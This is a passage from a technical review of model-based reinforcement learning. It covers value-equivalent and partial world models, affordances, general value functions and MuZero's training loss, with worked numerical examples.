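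The model is no longer value equivalent if V also includes a second function that is 1 at s3 and 0 everywhere else. The action never leads to s3, so this function's true average is 0, but its average under the model is 1. Whether the model is correct therefore depends on what the designer intends to compute with it. It has no fault if the agent maximises expected reward and only ever uses the first function, but like Lehnert and Littman's reward-predictive representations, it leaves out the risk of a bad outcome.

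The example also shows how a natural training method would favour the model that always predicts s3 over the true transition model. An agent learning from experience sees one next state at a time, so the method draws one next state from the model and penalises the squared difference between its value and the value of the state that actually followed. The states drawn from the true model have values of 0 or 10, independently of the real outcome, so the difference is 10 half the time and the average penalty is 50. The model that always predicts s3 is off by 5 every time, so its average penalty is only 25.

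Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that the whole family of such losses, in which they include MuZero's, has this defect when the model is random. The penalty contains an extra term equal to the variance of the model's predicted values, which pushes the model towards predictions that vary too little. They correct the loss by drawing at least two next states from the model for each real one, estimating the variance from these draws, and subtracting that estimate. With this correction, both models in the example would have an average penalty of 25. They also prove that a deterministic model can get one-step values right in a random environment, as the s3 model does here. This helps explain why methods with deterministic models have worked well without the correction, though in some of their tests a random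 model with a corrected loss did better.

### Why the class of equivalent models shrinks

Each policy in Π and each function in V adds equations that the model must satisfy, so enlarging either set can eliminate models but cannot add any. The true model satisfies every equation, so it always remains if the agent can represent it.

Adding a function to V or a policy to Π does not always rule out more models. A model that gives the right averages for two functions also gives the right average for any weighted sum of them, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A function therefore adds a new condition only if it is not a weighted sum of functions already in V. The same applies to policies, state by state. A policy that mixes actions in some state adds nothing there if Π already covers each of those actions in that state. So Π needs only one policy per action,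 such as "always go left" and "always go right", to cover every possible policy.

Grimm and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that the rewards are known, that Π contains m policies and V contains k functions, and that none of these is redundant in the sense just described. With |S| states and |A| actions, the transition models that remain form a set with at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions, meaning independent numbers that are still free to vary. Take 10 states and 4 actions. A transition table has 40 rows of 10 probabilities, and since each row must add up to 1, nine numbers per row are free, or 360 in total. With 4 policies and 5 functions, at most 10 × (40 − 20) = 200 remain. With 4 policies and 10 functions the bound is 0, and only the true model is left.

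The bound depends on the product mk, but adding functions can't make up for missing policies. With one policy and all 10 functions, the bound falls only to 300, because the functions give no information about actions that the policy never takes. The bound is slightly loose because it ignores the fact that each row adds up to 1, which already fixes the average of any constant function. With 4 policies, 9 functions are enough to determine the model, as long as no weighted sum of them is constant.

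This theorem describes what follows when a designer imposes conditions on a model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) instead examines which transition model an outsider can compute from an agent's Q-values, without assuming that anyone has chosen a full set of functions and policies for the purpose.

The theorem is reassuring because value equivalence over all policies and all functions leads to the true model. But requiring equivalence for every function doesn't simplify the model, and if the agent can't represent the true model, no model it can represent will meet all the conditions. The practical benefit comes from keeping the set of functions V small, and Grimm and colleagues give two ways to do so.

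The environment can limit which functions a model must be right for. Planning starts from some function and applies Bellman updates repeatedly, so the model only has to be right for the functions that come up along the way. In the environment with states X, Y and Z, both Y and Z always lead to X, so updating a function that gives them the same value produces another function that does too. A planner that starts with such a function only encounters functions of this kind, and a model with the correct probability of X is as good for it as the true model.

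The other relies on the agent's own limits. If the agent represents every value function as a weighted sum of 20 features, it is enough to put those features in V. For example, an agent that sorts states into clusters and stores one value per cluster can use nothing in a model beyond the probability of moving to each cluster.

### Tests with limited models

Grimm and colleagues tested the idea in three small environments. In Four Rooms, the agent walks towards a rewarded corner of a 68-square grid. Each move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent slides a paddle left or right to meet a falling ball. In Cart-pole, whose state is described by five continuous numbers, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright.

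In each test, an agent acting at random collected a million transitions. The researchers fitted one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence, computed a policy from each, and measured how much reward the policies earned in the real environment. They limited the capacity of both models in the same way. In Four Rooms and Catch, they forced each transition table to have a low rank by splitting every transition into two stages. The model probabilistically assigns the current state to one of k hidden groups, and the group alone determines the probabilities of the next state, so a small k limits how much detail the model can represent. In Cart-pole, they put a similar limit on the layers of a neural network, and fitted the maximum-likelihood model by minimising the squared error of the predicted state.

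In one set of tests, V contained the true value functions of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalent models led to better policies than the most likely models in every setting in the main results, and the gap was widest at low ranks. However, computing those value functions requires the true transition probabilities, which an agent wouldn't have. A second set of tests, in Catch and Cart-pole, is more convincing because V contained functions that the agent could represent, such as state clusters or neural networks with random weights, which can be chosen without knowing the environment's values. The value-equivalent models again did clearly better. In Cart-pole, a fixed collection of random networks would have had to be very large, so the researchers drew five new ones at every training step.

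These results support Grimm and colleagues' argument about capacity in the conditions for which they made it. The environments are small, the data cover them thoroughly, and the model is severely limited. The tests don't show how much a model with spare capacity would benefit.

### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition requires a model to give the correct result after a single Bellman update, but a planner applies many updates and usually needs only the final values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines an order-k version, in which the model must match the environment after k updates but may differ in between. If V is closed under the environment's updates, a model that is correct after every 2 updates is also correct after every 4, 6 or 8. Replacing k with one of its multiples therefore never shrinks the class of value-equivalent models.

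As k goes to infinity, repeated updates converge to the policy's value function from any starting function, so the designer no longer has to choose V. The condition becomes proper value equivalence, which requires the model to give the same value function as the environment for every policy in Π.

A loop of two states shows how much weaker this condition is. The agent's only action moves it from one state to the other, with a reward of 1 for leaving the first and 0 for leaving the second. With γ = 0.9, the states are worth 5.26 and 4.74. A model could instead keep the agent in place, with a reward of 0.526 per step in the first state and 0.474 in the second. A constant reward is worth ten times its size at this discount, so the values are again 5.26 and 4.74. However, one Bellman update starting from zero gives 1 and 0 in the environment but 0.526 and 0.474 in the model. The model therefore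 fails the one-step condition, but it satisfies the proper one even though its rewards and transitions are both wrong.

Using more policies constrains a model more tightly, because the same transition probabilities must give the right values under all of them. Grimm and colleagues show that several models may still meet this requirement, even when Π contains every policy. They illustrate this in a 104-square version of Four Rooms, where a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. For each of several orders, they trained 120 models from random starting points. The trained models differed more from one another at higher orders, as the theory predicts.

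They then simulated 5,000 walks in one of the properly value-equivalent models, using the best policy for the real environment. Many of the walks moved diagonally, which the environment doesn't allow. Grimm and colleagues explain that such errors must balance out, because the policies have the same values in the model as in the environment. For example, suppose three squares in a row have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and a move in the real environment takes the agent from the first to the second. A model could instead move the agent to the third square with probability 0.474 and otherwise leave it where it is. These two errors cancel out, because the average value of the next square is still 0.474 × 10 + 0.526 × 8.1, or about 9. Training used 100,000 sampled policies and a finite number of steps, so the values in the experiment match only approximately.

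Despite such errors, planning with any model that is properly value equivalent for all policies gives an optimal policy. Each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, so a policy that is best in the model is also best in the environment.

The argument involves only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, because at least one of them is always optimal. The model may therefore give the wrong values for policies that act at random. Leaving random policies out of Π can allow more models to count as value equivalent, so an agent with little capacity is more likely to be able to represent one. Grimm and colleagues limited their Four Rooms models to ranks between 20 and 104 and trained some on deterministic policies and others on random variants. At lower ranks, the models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans than the others.

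### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if Π contains every deterministic policy. A missing policy may be the only optimal one, and the model may undervalue it. Four Rooms with 104 squares and 4 actions has 4^104 deterministic policies, or about 4 × 10^62. No agent can check them all, and most agents don't know the true value function of even one. Grimm and colleagues prove that an agent can instead train its model on rough value estimates. Part of the resulting error shrinks as the estimates improve, and the rest depends on how well the model reproduces updates of those estimates. They use this result to link MuZero's training to proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that MuZero is currently following. Their open questions are what happens when equivalence is only approximate and what one can guarantee for a smaller set of policies.

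Requiring a model to give the correct value for every policy also conflicts with the aim of ignoring irrelevant detail. Suppose a corridor leads to the hall of the earlier maze, and the hall has a lamp that is on half the time at random and has no effect on doors or rewards. A good model should be free to leave the lamp always on. But one of the deterministic policies is "go west if the lamp is on, otherwise go east". Its value in the hall is 7.29 with the lamp on and 4.05 with it off, which average 5.67, so its true value in the corridor is 0.9 × 5.67 = 5.10. In the model with the lamp always on, its value there is 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. Because the model gets this policy's value wrong, it is outside the class that the theorem covers.

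Grimm and colleagues avoid the conflict in their result on irrelevant features by assuming that no policy in Π has a value that depends on those features. This is enough for good planning if the planner also considers only policies that ignore the lamp, since one of those is optimal, but someone has to know in advance that the lamp is irrelevant.

The second major limit is that a policy's value function depends on the reward, so every form of value equivalence with a small V is tied to one task or a few. In the example with s1, s2 and s3, suppose a new task makes s1 worth 2 and s2 worth 4, so the true average is 3. The model still predicts s3, and nothing in its training makes the new value of s3 equal 3. A successor representation would handle this change if the policy stayed the same. Adding tasks adds functions to V, so the shrinking theorem applies. With enough different tasks, only the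 true transition model may be left.

### How much to model, and how much data it takes

An agent may lack the capacity for exact value equivalence, in which case it must decide which errors to accept. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) treats this choice as a compression problem. It uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that describes how much information must be stored to keep errors below a given level. Here, the error is the value lost by planning with a simplified model, and the information is what the agent has to learn about the environment. The agent can look for the simplest model that keeps the loss below a chosen limit, or for the best model within a fixed limit on information. This method makes the trade-off explicit, but the agent has to maintain probabilities over possible environments and compute a compressed target from them, which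 is demanding in large environments.

Theory on how much data an agent needs weakens one possible argument for value equivalence. It might seem wasteful to estimate a full transition table when only values matter. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the plain approach, in which the agent draws the same number of samples for every state and action, uses the observed frequencies as its transition model, and plans. It finds a policy within ε of optimal from a total of roughly

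|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no method can do better in general. The number grows in proportion to |S|, while the number of transition probabilities grows with its square. In a large environment, the agent can therefore plan well long before it has a reliable estimate of the transitions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same conclusion for agents that learn from recorded data, and remarks that planning can succeed "even when model estimation is completely off".

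The reason is close to the idea behind value equivalence. Suppose that an action can lead to any of 10,000 states and the agent has tried it 100 times. The agent's estimated probability is zero for at least 9,900 of those states, so it estimates the distribution very poorly. But if the states have fixed values between 0 and 10, its estimate of the average next value has a standard error of at most 0.5. An ordinary table of frequencies is therefore approximately value equivalent without any special training. These results assume a separate entry for every state and action, which an agent with limited capacity can't store. They suggest that value-equivalent training is useful mainly because capacity is limited, as Grimm and colleagues argued, and much less because it saves data.

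Value-based training can also come with guarantees about data efficiency. In 2020, Ayoub and colleagues proposed value-targeted regression, which fits the model to predict the agent's latest value estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, under standard assumptions, the bounds on the reward this agent loses while learning match those of other methods that explore using optimistic assumptions about what is still uncertain.

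For large neural networks, the evidence has to come from experiments. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, used only recorded data to train a model for planning how to reach arbitrary goals. The network turns each observation into a latent state and predicts later latent states from the agent's actions. It is trained only to predict value, so its predicted latent states don't have to match the real ones. If the recorded agent reached a goal d steps after some moment, d and the discount determine the value at that moment, and the network learns to predict this value from its predicted latent state.

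On 17 datasets that describe the state directly, Hu and Xu's agent had an average success rate of 63.2%, against 32.9% for the strongest comparable model-free methods. On 13 image datasets, it was 37.6% against 27.5%. The agent also differs in its kind of policy and in how it searches for actions, so value prediction can't explain the whole difference. In a more direct comparison, Hu and Xu trained the model to predict latent states as well as values. This reduced the error in its predicted states by orders of magnitude, but it also lowered the success rate.

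On the value-equivalence view, planning needs a model that predicts values, not an accurate simulator. This describes the training target fairly, but the model may contain more information about the world than its prediction error suggests, because it has to give the right value for many goals. If the distance to every goal can be read from a latent state, that state contains a good deal of information about where the agent is, even if it is far from the vector that the network would compute from the real observation.

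## Partial models: predicting some features, actions or states

The omissions in a partial model are chosen in advance, unlike the errors in a value-equivalent model, which can involve anything that leaves the values unchanged. A partial model may omit features of the state, such as the lamp in the hall of the maze. It may also cover only some actions in some states, or predict where a long course of action ends without predicting the steps in between.

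The main reason to leave things out of a model is to keep it small. If a room with 100 positions also has 20 lights that flicker independently, the number of states rises from 100 to about 105 million. An agent can't fill in a table of that size, and it doesn't need to if the lights have no effect on its task.

### How much an abstraction keeps

A state abstraction treats several states as one. Suppose an agent can be at position A, B or C, in view of a light that is on half the time at random. Going forward from A leads to B without a reward. Going forward from B gives 10 and ends the episode, and going forward from C gives 9 and ends it. The agent can also wait where it is for a step. With γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values are:

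| Position | Forward | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8.1 |
| B | 10 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 8.1 |

A full transition model has six states, since the light can be on or off at each position.

Bisimulation merges two states only if they meet Lehnert and Littman's condition for grouping states, which is that every action has the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group from either state. Here it removes the light and keeps the three positions separate. The agent can still predict the reward for any sequence of actions, and can reuse the three-state model if the rewards at the positions change.

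A looser abstraction merges all states with the same optimal Q-values, so A and C become one state, leaving two in total. This is enough to act optimally, but the merged state's transitions are a blend of those from A and C. If the agent visits A and C equally often, its model predicts an average reward of 4.5 for going forward and an even chance of moving to B. The resulting Q-value is 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 9, which is correct. But if the reward at B rises to 20, going forward is worth 18 from A and 9 from C, while the model gives 13.5 for both.

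Bisimulation is safer but often merges few states. If the light changed the reward by a thousandth, bisimulation would have to keep it. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate abstractions because exact ones don't help when no two situations are exactly alike. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, consider reusing an abstraction in other environments, which works only if the information it leaves out is irrelevant there too.

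### Why predicting one feature may require others

Leaving out features is harder when the agent can't observe the full state. *Simple Local Models for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Talvitie and Singh, 2008) defines a local model as one that makes only certain predictions in certain situations. Its example is a row of white pixels with one black pixel, the "ball", which moves along the row and reverses at the ends. To predict whether a given pixel will be black next, an agent must also observe the pixels on either side, because the ball can only arrive from one of them.

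*Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) shows that a generative model of these three pixels would not be much smaller than a model of the whole row. A generative model predicts everything it takes as an observation, so it must also predict when the ball will come back to the three pixels, which depends on how long ago it left. For a row of k pixels where the ball moves at every step, both models need 2k − 2 hidden states, or 18 for 10 pixels.

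Their alternative, a prediction profile model, takes the neighbouring pixels as input instead of predicting them. It has three states however long the row is. The same method works for Three Card Monte, a street game in which a dealer shows the player an ace, turns the cards over and keeps swapping them. A generative model must predict the dealer's next swap, which may depend on a complicated decision. A prediction profile model only tracks the ace, so it also needs just three states, one for each possible position of the ace.

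That is all the player needs to win, but the model can't simulate the game, because it would need the dealer's future swaps as inputs. The player can't use it to work out how likely the ace is to be on the left after ten more swaps. An agent can plan several steps ahead with a partial model only if the model predicts its own future inputs, apart from the agent's actions.

Combining several local models can supply some of the missing predictions. Talvitie and Singh (2008) multiply the models' probabilities, which is correct only if the predictions are independent given the past. In their version of the example, the ball stays put half the time. If it is in pixel 4 and heading for pixel 5, the models for these two pixels each correctly predict black with probability 0.5. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that there will be two balls and 0.25 that there will be none. Talvitie and Singh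 also had to specify by hand what each local model should predict and what it could ignore.

### General value functions

A general value function predicts the total of any chosen signal, which need not be the reward for the agent's task. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, in *Horde* (2011), built a robot architecture from many such predictions. Each comes from a separate learner, or "demon", with its own policy, reward function, rule for stopping and terminal reward. If the demon's policy starts in state s and stops after T steps, its value is

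v(s) = E[r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T + z_T],

where r_1 to r_T are the demon's own rewards along the way and z_T is its terminal reward.

Suppose a demon in the original maze receives no rewards along the way, stops at either box, and receives a terminal reward of 1 at the red box and 0 at the blue one. Its value in the hall is the probability of ending at the red box, which is 0.4 under the coin-tossing policy and 0.8 under "always west". If it instead received a reward of 1 per step and no terminal reward, its value would be the expected number of steps to a box. Successor representations also fit this form, with a reward of 1 for each visit to a chosen state and a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step.

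*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) describes general value functions as a way to represent facts about how the world behaves. It reports that in earlier work a mobile robot learned thousands of them accurately in real time, but only for one policy at a time. Horde's demons can learn off-policy, meaning they learn about one policy while the robot follows another.

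A set of demons isn't a simulator, even if it makes thousands of accurate predictions. Suppose one demon gives a 0.5 probability that the robot will hit a wall before it stops, and another gives a 0.5 probability that it will enter a dark area. Both could be right whether the two events always occur together or never do. A third demon could predict the probability of both events, but someone would have to set it up and the robot would have to learn it. An agent can compare the predicted results of the policies its demons cover, much as it can with a library of successor features, but it generally can't work out the result of a new sequence of actions.

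### Affordances: modelling only some actions

The psychologist James Gibson used "affordances" for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. Water affords swimming to a fish, for example. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turn this into a rule for which transitions to model. Each action a has an intent I_a, which gives the distribution of next states that the action is meant to produce from each state. The affordance set contains the pairs of state and action for which the real outcome is close enough to the intended one:

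AF = {(s,a) : d(I_a(s), P(·|s,a)) ≤ ε}.

Here d is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If the intent of "left" is to move one square left, the action is afforded everywhere except in squares with a wall immediately to the left. Intents don't depend on reward, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who wants to sleep.

The agent learns transitions only for pairs in AF, and treats all others as impossible when it plans. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy loses no more value than

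(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × (2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π| / δ) / 2n)),

where R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of samples for each pair, and Π is the set of policies that could be optimal given the afforded actions. The first term in the second bracket is the cost of inaccurate intents. The second is the cost of limited data, which is lower for a smaller affordance set. In an environment with 100 states, cutting the actions from four to two in every state reduces this term by about a quarter, if δ is 0.05 and Π is as large as it can be.

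The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no policy is worth more than 10, yet an ε of 0.01 adds 3.6 to the possible loss. More data reduces only the second term, so it doesn't help an agent whose affordance set excludes the one good action in some state.

### Skipping intermediate steps

*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) applies affordances to options, which are courses of action with their own policy and stopping rule, such as "drive to the red stop". An option model predicts the total reward, the duration and the state in which the option ends, but not the route. Planning therefore takes fewer steps, but the model depends on the option's policy, just as a successor representation depends on the policy it was learned for. If roadworks block a square, the agent must relearn the model of every option whose route crosses it.

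They tested this in a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four stops on a 5 × 5 grid. With 500 states and 75 options, there are 37,500 state-option pairs. Leaving out the options that only drive somewhere reduced this to 25,000 pairs and made no significant difference. The smallest hand-made set contained the 4,000 pairs that end at the four stops. Using this set to collect data and fit its model, the agent learned to deliver passengers from much less experience. It could also learn the affordances from a list of eight intents, which cut the set to 2,000 pairs and reduced the data it needed even further.

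Restricting only the planner didn't improve the success rate. In this test, the benefit came from learning fewer transitions, as the data term in the bound would suggest. However, the designers had chosen intents that matched the task, and the success rate doesn't measure how much computation the planner saves.

Computation matters more in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), where a large language model predicts what happens when a simulated robot arm moves blocks on a table. The planner could try any action with the full model, but with the partial model, the language model first listed actions that seemed possible and the planner tried only those. Each search was limited to four simulations, and the results are averages over four runs.

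| Three blocks | Search score | Simulations used | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model, correct affordances supplied | 5 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The partial model made the search more successful but didn't reduce the number of calls, because listing the possible actions also takes calls. It also did better with seven blocks, averaging a reward of 0.21 compared with −0.84, but its results varied widely between runs. The difference between the last two rows shows how much the results depend on correct affordances. Wrong affordances still made planning fail badly in another test that replaced the language model with a perfect simulator.

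The same paper shows why this happens. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of 4 actions, and the agent can choose from 20 actions at each step. Random search takes 20^4 = 160,000 attempts on average. If a partial model allows only 5 actions, including all the necessary ones, the average is 5^4 = 625. If a necessary action is excluded, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small share of the probability. With a share of 0.1, the average is about 950 attempts if no necessary action is excluded and about 26,000 if one is. They also prove that an agent can adjust this share automatically and need at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as with the best share, where L is the length of the sequence. That factor is about 30 here, enough to cancel the reduction in attempts when a necessary action is excluded, but it matters less in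 larger searches.

Their other theorem, which is closer to Richens and colleagues' result, covers agents that can reliably complete sequences of up to n subgoals using their afforded actions. An outsider can compute an approximate transition model for those actions from such an agent's policy. The characteristic error is about 0.055 if the agent's success rate is within 0.1 of the best possible and n is 100. The block experiments don't test this theorem, since the researchers asked the language model for its predictions directly.

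### Minimal value-equivalent partial models

*Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2023) combines partial models with value equivalence. Its models omit features of the state. Alver and Precup call a model value-equivalent if every policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment, and minimal if it includes only the features needed for this. Their condition is weaker than Grimm and colleagues', because the model may give other policies the wrong values. Their first theorem, that planning with such a model loses no value, is true by definition.

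They illustrate this with a squirrel that must cross a row of 16 squares to reach a nut. A hawk patrols above at five times the squirrel's speed, and the squirrel can hide in bushes. The state also includes a cloud, the wind and the weather. A minimal model needs only the positions of the squirrel and the hawk and the hawk's direction, which have at most 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 combinations. The time for one sweep of Bellman updates grows with the square of the number of states, so adding one two-valued feature quadruples that time.

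Alver and Precup compared seven hand-made models. The one with just the three relevant features lost no value. Another included both positions, the cloud and the wind, but not the hawk's direction, and it lost a lot of value. When the agent had to estimate the transitions using 3 to 20 samples per state and action, the three-feature model also led to better plans than larger models that included the same features.

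They then tried to make neural networks find the relevant features. The agent had to reach a goal in one room while obstacles moved about in another room and never got in its way. They trained three agents and tested them with obstacles of other colours and shapes, and with none at all:

| What shaped the agent's features | Obstacles in training | After irrelevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Value and model predictions | Blue balls | Failed |
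| Value predictions only | Blue balls | Partly succeeded |
| Value predictions only | Balls of four colours | Succeeded |

The regular agent failed even when the obstacles were gone. In the larger version of the room, it also got worse as the planner looked at more simulated steps (20, 40 and 80), while the agent in the last row stayed close to optimal. The first two rows suggest that training features on values alone helps. The effect of variety is harder to judge, because Alver and Precup didn't train a regular agent on all four colours. They infer from its behaviour that the best agent ignored the obstacles, and they describe their training methods as heuristics.

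### When an omitted feature starts to matter

A partial model is sufficient for planning if it meets two conditions. The features it keeps, together with the agent's actions, must determine the probabilities of the next features and the expected rewards, and the actions it covers must be enough for a good plan. A model can start or stop meeting these conditions after the agent has learned it.

Suppose that, in the example with positions A, B and C, going forward from B now gives a reward of 10 only if the light is on, and ends the episode either way. An agent that includes the light in its model goes forward when it is on and waits when it is off. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8.18) = 8.18, so arriving at B is worth 9.09 on average. An agent that leaves out the light can learn only that going forward gives an average reward of 5. Waiting would delay that reward and give the agent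 no new information, so it always goes forward. More data makes its estimate of 5 more precise but doesn't improve its choice. Its only clue is that a previously certain reward now varies. Lehnert and Littman's agent had a similar problem when a different dial on its lock broke.

An agent that can change its features is more likely to adapt. Alver and Precup also changed the task so that reaching the goal gave a reward only if the agent had picked up a key, and let the three agents continue training. The regular agent failed to adapt. The agent that had trained on four colours adapted fastest, even though its earlier training had not required it to represent a key. The key was visible in the image, so the network could still learn to use it.

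## MuZero: how its model is trained, used and tested

Training determines what MuZero's model leaves out, whereas the designers of a partial model often choose this by hand. The model has to predict rewards, values and good moves, and it can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi at a superhuman level by using the rules to search ahead. MuZero searches in a similar way but has to learn what its moves lead to, so it can also play Atari video games from the screen image.

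Researchers had trained models on value before MuZero. The Predictron (2017) learned a model that predicts values but doesn't take actions as inputs. TreeQN (2018) built a small search tree inside a neural network and trained the whole tree to output Q-values. Value Prediction Networks (2017) came closest to MuZero because they predict rewards and values for real sequences of actions. However, they have no learned policy to guide their search. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain why all these systems work.

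### Three networks and a search tree

MuZero's model has three parts, which it trains together. The representation network h turns recent observations into a latent state. In Go, these are the last eight board positions, and in Atari the last 32 screen images and actions. The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction network f takes a latent state and gives a value and a policy. In symbols,

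s^0 = h(observations), (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k), (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k),

where k counts imagined steps. To look three moves ahead, the program applies h once and g three times. It uses no observations after the first step.

The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of latent states one branch at a time. Each simulation starts at s^0. In every state it reaches, it picks the action with the highest

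Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s,a), the policy prior, is the probability that f assigns to the action. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N(s) is the total over all actions, and c is about 1.25 in searches of this size.

Suppose the search has tried actions in some state 100 times, so √N(s) is 10. It has tried action A 80 times, with an average value of 0.6 and a prior of 0.7, so A scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.71. It has tried action B only 4 times, with an average value of 0.5. If B has a prior of 0.1, it scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.75, and the search tries B next. If B has a prior of 0.01, it scores 0.53, and the search tries A again. The policy prior therefore largely determines which parts of the model the search uses.

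When a simulation picks an action that the search hasn't tried in that state, g and f compute the new latent state with its reward, value and policy. The program adds the discounted predicted rewards along the branch to the discounted value at its end, and averages the result into Q for each action along the branch. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. After the simulations, the agent samples an action, with probabilities based on how often the search tried each one.

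MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root of its search tree, where the environment can supply the legal ones. Deeper in the tree, it has no rules to apply and relies on the network having learned that illegal moves never occur in play. The search can even continue past the end of a game, so MuZero trains the network to keep predicting the final result there.

### What the loss asks of the latent state

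For training, MuZero takes a moment t from a recorded game and runs its model forward for K = 5 steps, using the actions that the agent actually took. The loss is

Σ [ℓ^r(u_(t+k), r^k) + ℓ^v(z_(t+k), v^k) + ℓ^p(π_(t+k), p^k)],

summed over the steps k, plus a small penalty on large network weights. Each ℓ measures the difference between a target and a prediction:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
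| Reward r^k | The reward the agent received at that step |
| Policy p^k | How often the search tried each action at that step |
| Value v^k | In board games, the final result; in Atari, the discounted rewards of the next n steps plus the discounted search value after them |

The loss has no term that compares a latent state with an observation, or the latent state predicted for three moves ahead with the one that h would compute from the real position three moves later. The latent states can therefore take any form that leads to accurate rewards, values and policies. Unlike value equivalence, the policy target requires different latent states for two positions with the same value but different best moves, even if merging them would leave every value correct.

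MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's, and it beat the best previous agent, which was model-free, on 42 of them. Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave the trained program more time to search. In Go, searching with the learned model worked about as well as searching with AlphaZero's perfect simulator for up to 10 seconds, although MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and the program already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the policy network alone. The Go result is good evidence that the model stays useful in searches much longer than those in training, though the policy prior still guided the longer searches.

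### A guarantee for one policy

Grimm and colleagues connected this loss to proper value equivalence. They simplified it to squared errors in reward and value, without the policy term, and treated the search values in the targets as equal to the network's own value estimates. Let π be the policy that the agent follows and v_π its true value function, and write T̃ for one Bellman update under π in the model. Then

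‖v_π − T̃^K v_π‖² ≤ C × (average loss),

where the left-hand side is a mean squared error over states, weighted by how often π visits them. It is zero if K updates in the model leave v_π unchanged, which is what proper value equivalence requires for π.

Training compares predictions with single outcomes, so the first step of the proof is to show that a small loss still implies accurate expected rewards and values. This holds because the mean squared error against single outcomes is never smaller than the squared error against their average. The loss also involves the network's estimate v instead of v_π. However, it penalises any gap between v and the n-step update of v in the environment, and v differs from v_π by at most 1/(1 − γ^n) times that gap.

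The model may also predict transitions into states that π rarely visits, where v could be badly wrong without adding much to the loss. Grimm and colleagues exclude this with a smoothness assumption, that the largest error in v at any state is less than g times the root mean square error under π, for some fixed number g. If v were wrong only in a state that the agent occupies one time in 10,000, the root mean square error would be a hundredth of the largest error, so g would have to be over 100.

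C can be large even when the assumption holds. With γ = 0.997, as in the Atari experiments, K = 5, n = 10 and g close to 1, the formula gives a C of about 4,800. An average loss of 0.01 would then still allow a typical error of nearly 7 in the updated values. In a random environment, even a perfect model can't bring the loss to zero, because single outcomes vary around their average. The bound explains why lowering MuZero's loss pushes the model towards value equivalence, but it gives little information about how close the model gets.

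It also covers only π, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. Suppose that, in the original maze, the agent always goes east. A model that is properly value equivalent for this policy must value the hall at 4.05, but its prediction for "west" can be anything. If it predicts that "west" always leads to the red box, the agent will try it and discover the error. If it predicts a dead end, planning keeps the agent going east, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the model.

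Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set of policies by periodically storing the agent's policy and value function. They added a second value loss that trains the model to predict the stored value functions as well. Its targets use the rewards from current play, reweighted to correct for differences between the old and current policies. They tested this on the 57 Atari games with 500 million frames of experience, a fortieth of what the original experiment used, and found a small but significant improvement in the median score. Their version of MuZero learned only from recent play. The usual version also trains on stored games from earlier policies, which may already provide some of the same benefit.

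### Testing the model on other policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how accurate MuZero's model is for other policies. They used Cart-pole, Atari Breakout and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. They trained 20 agents in Breakout and 30 in each of the other two environments, and saved the networks at many points during training.

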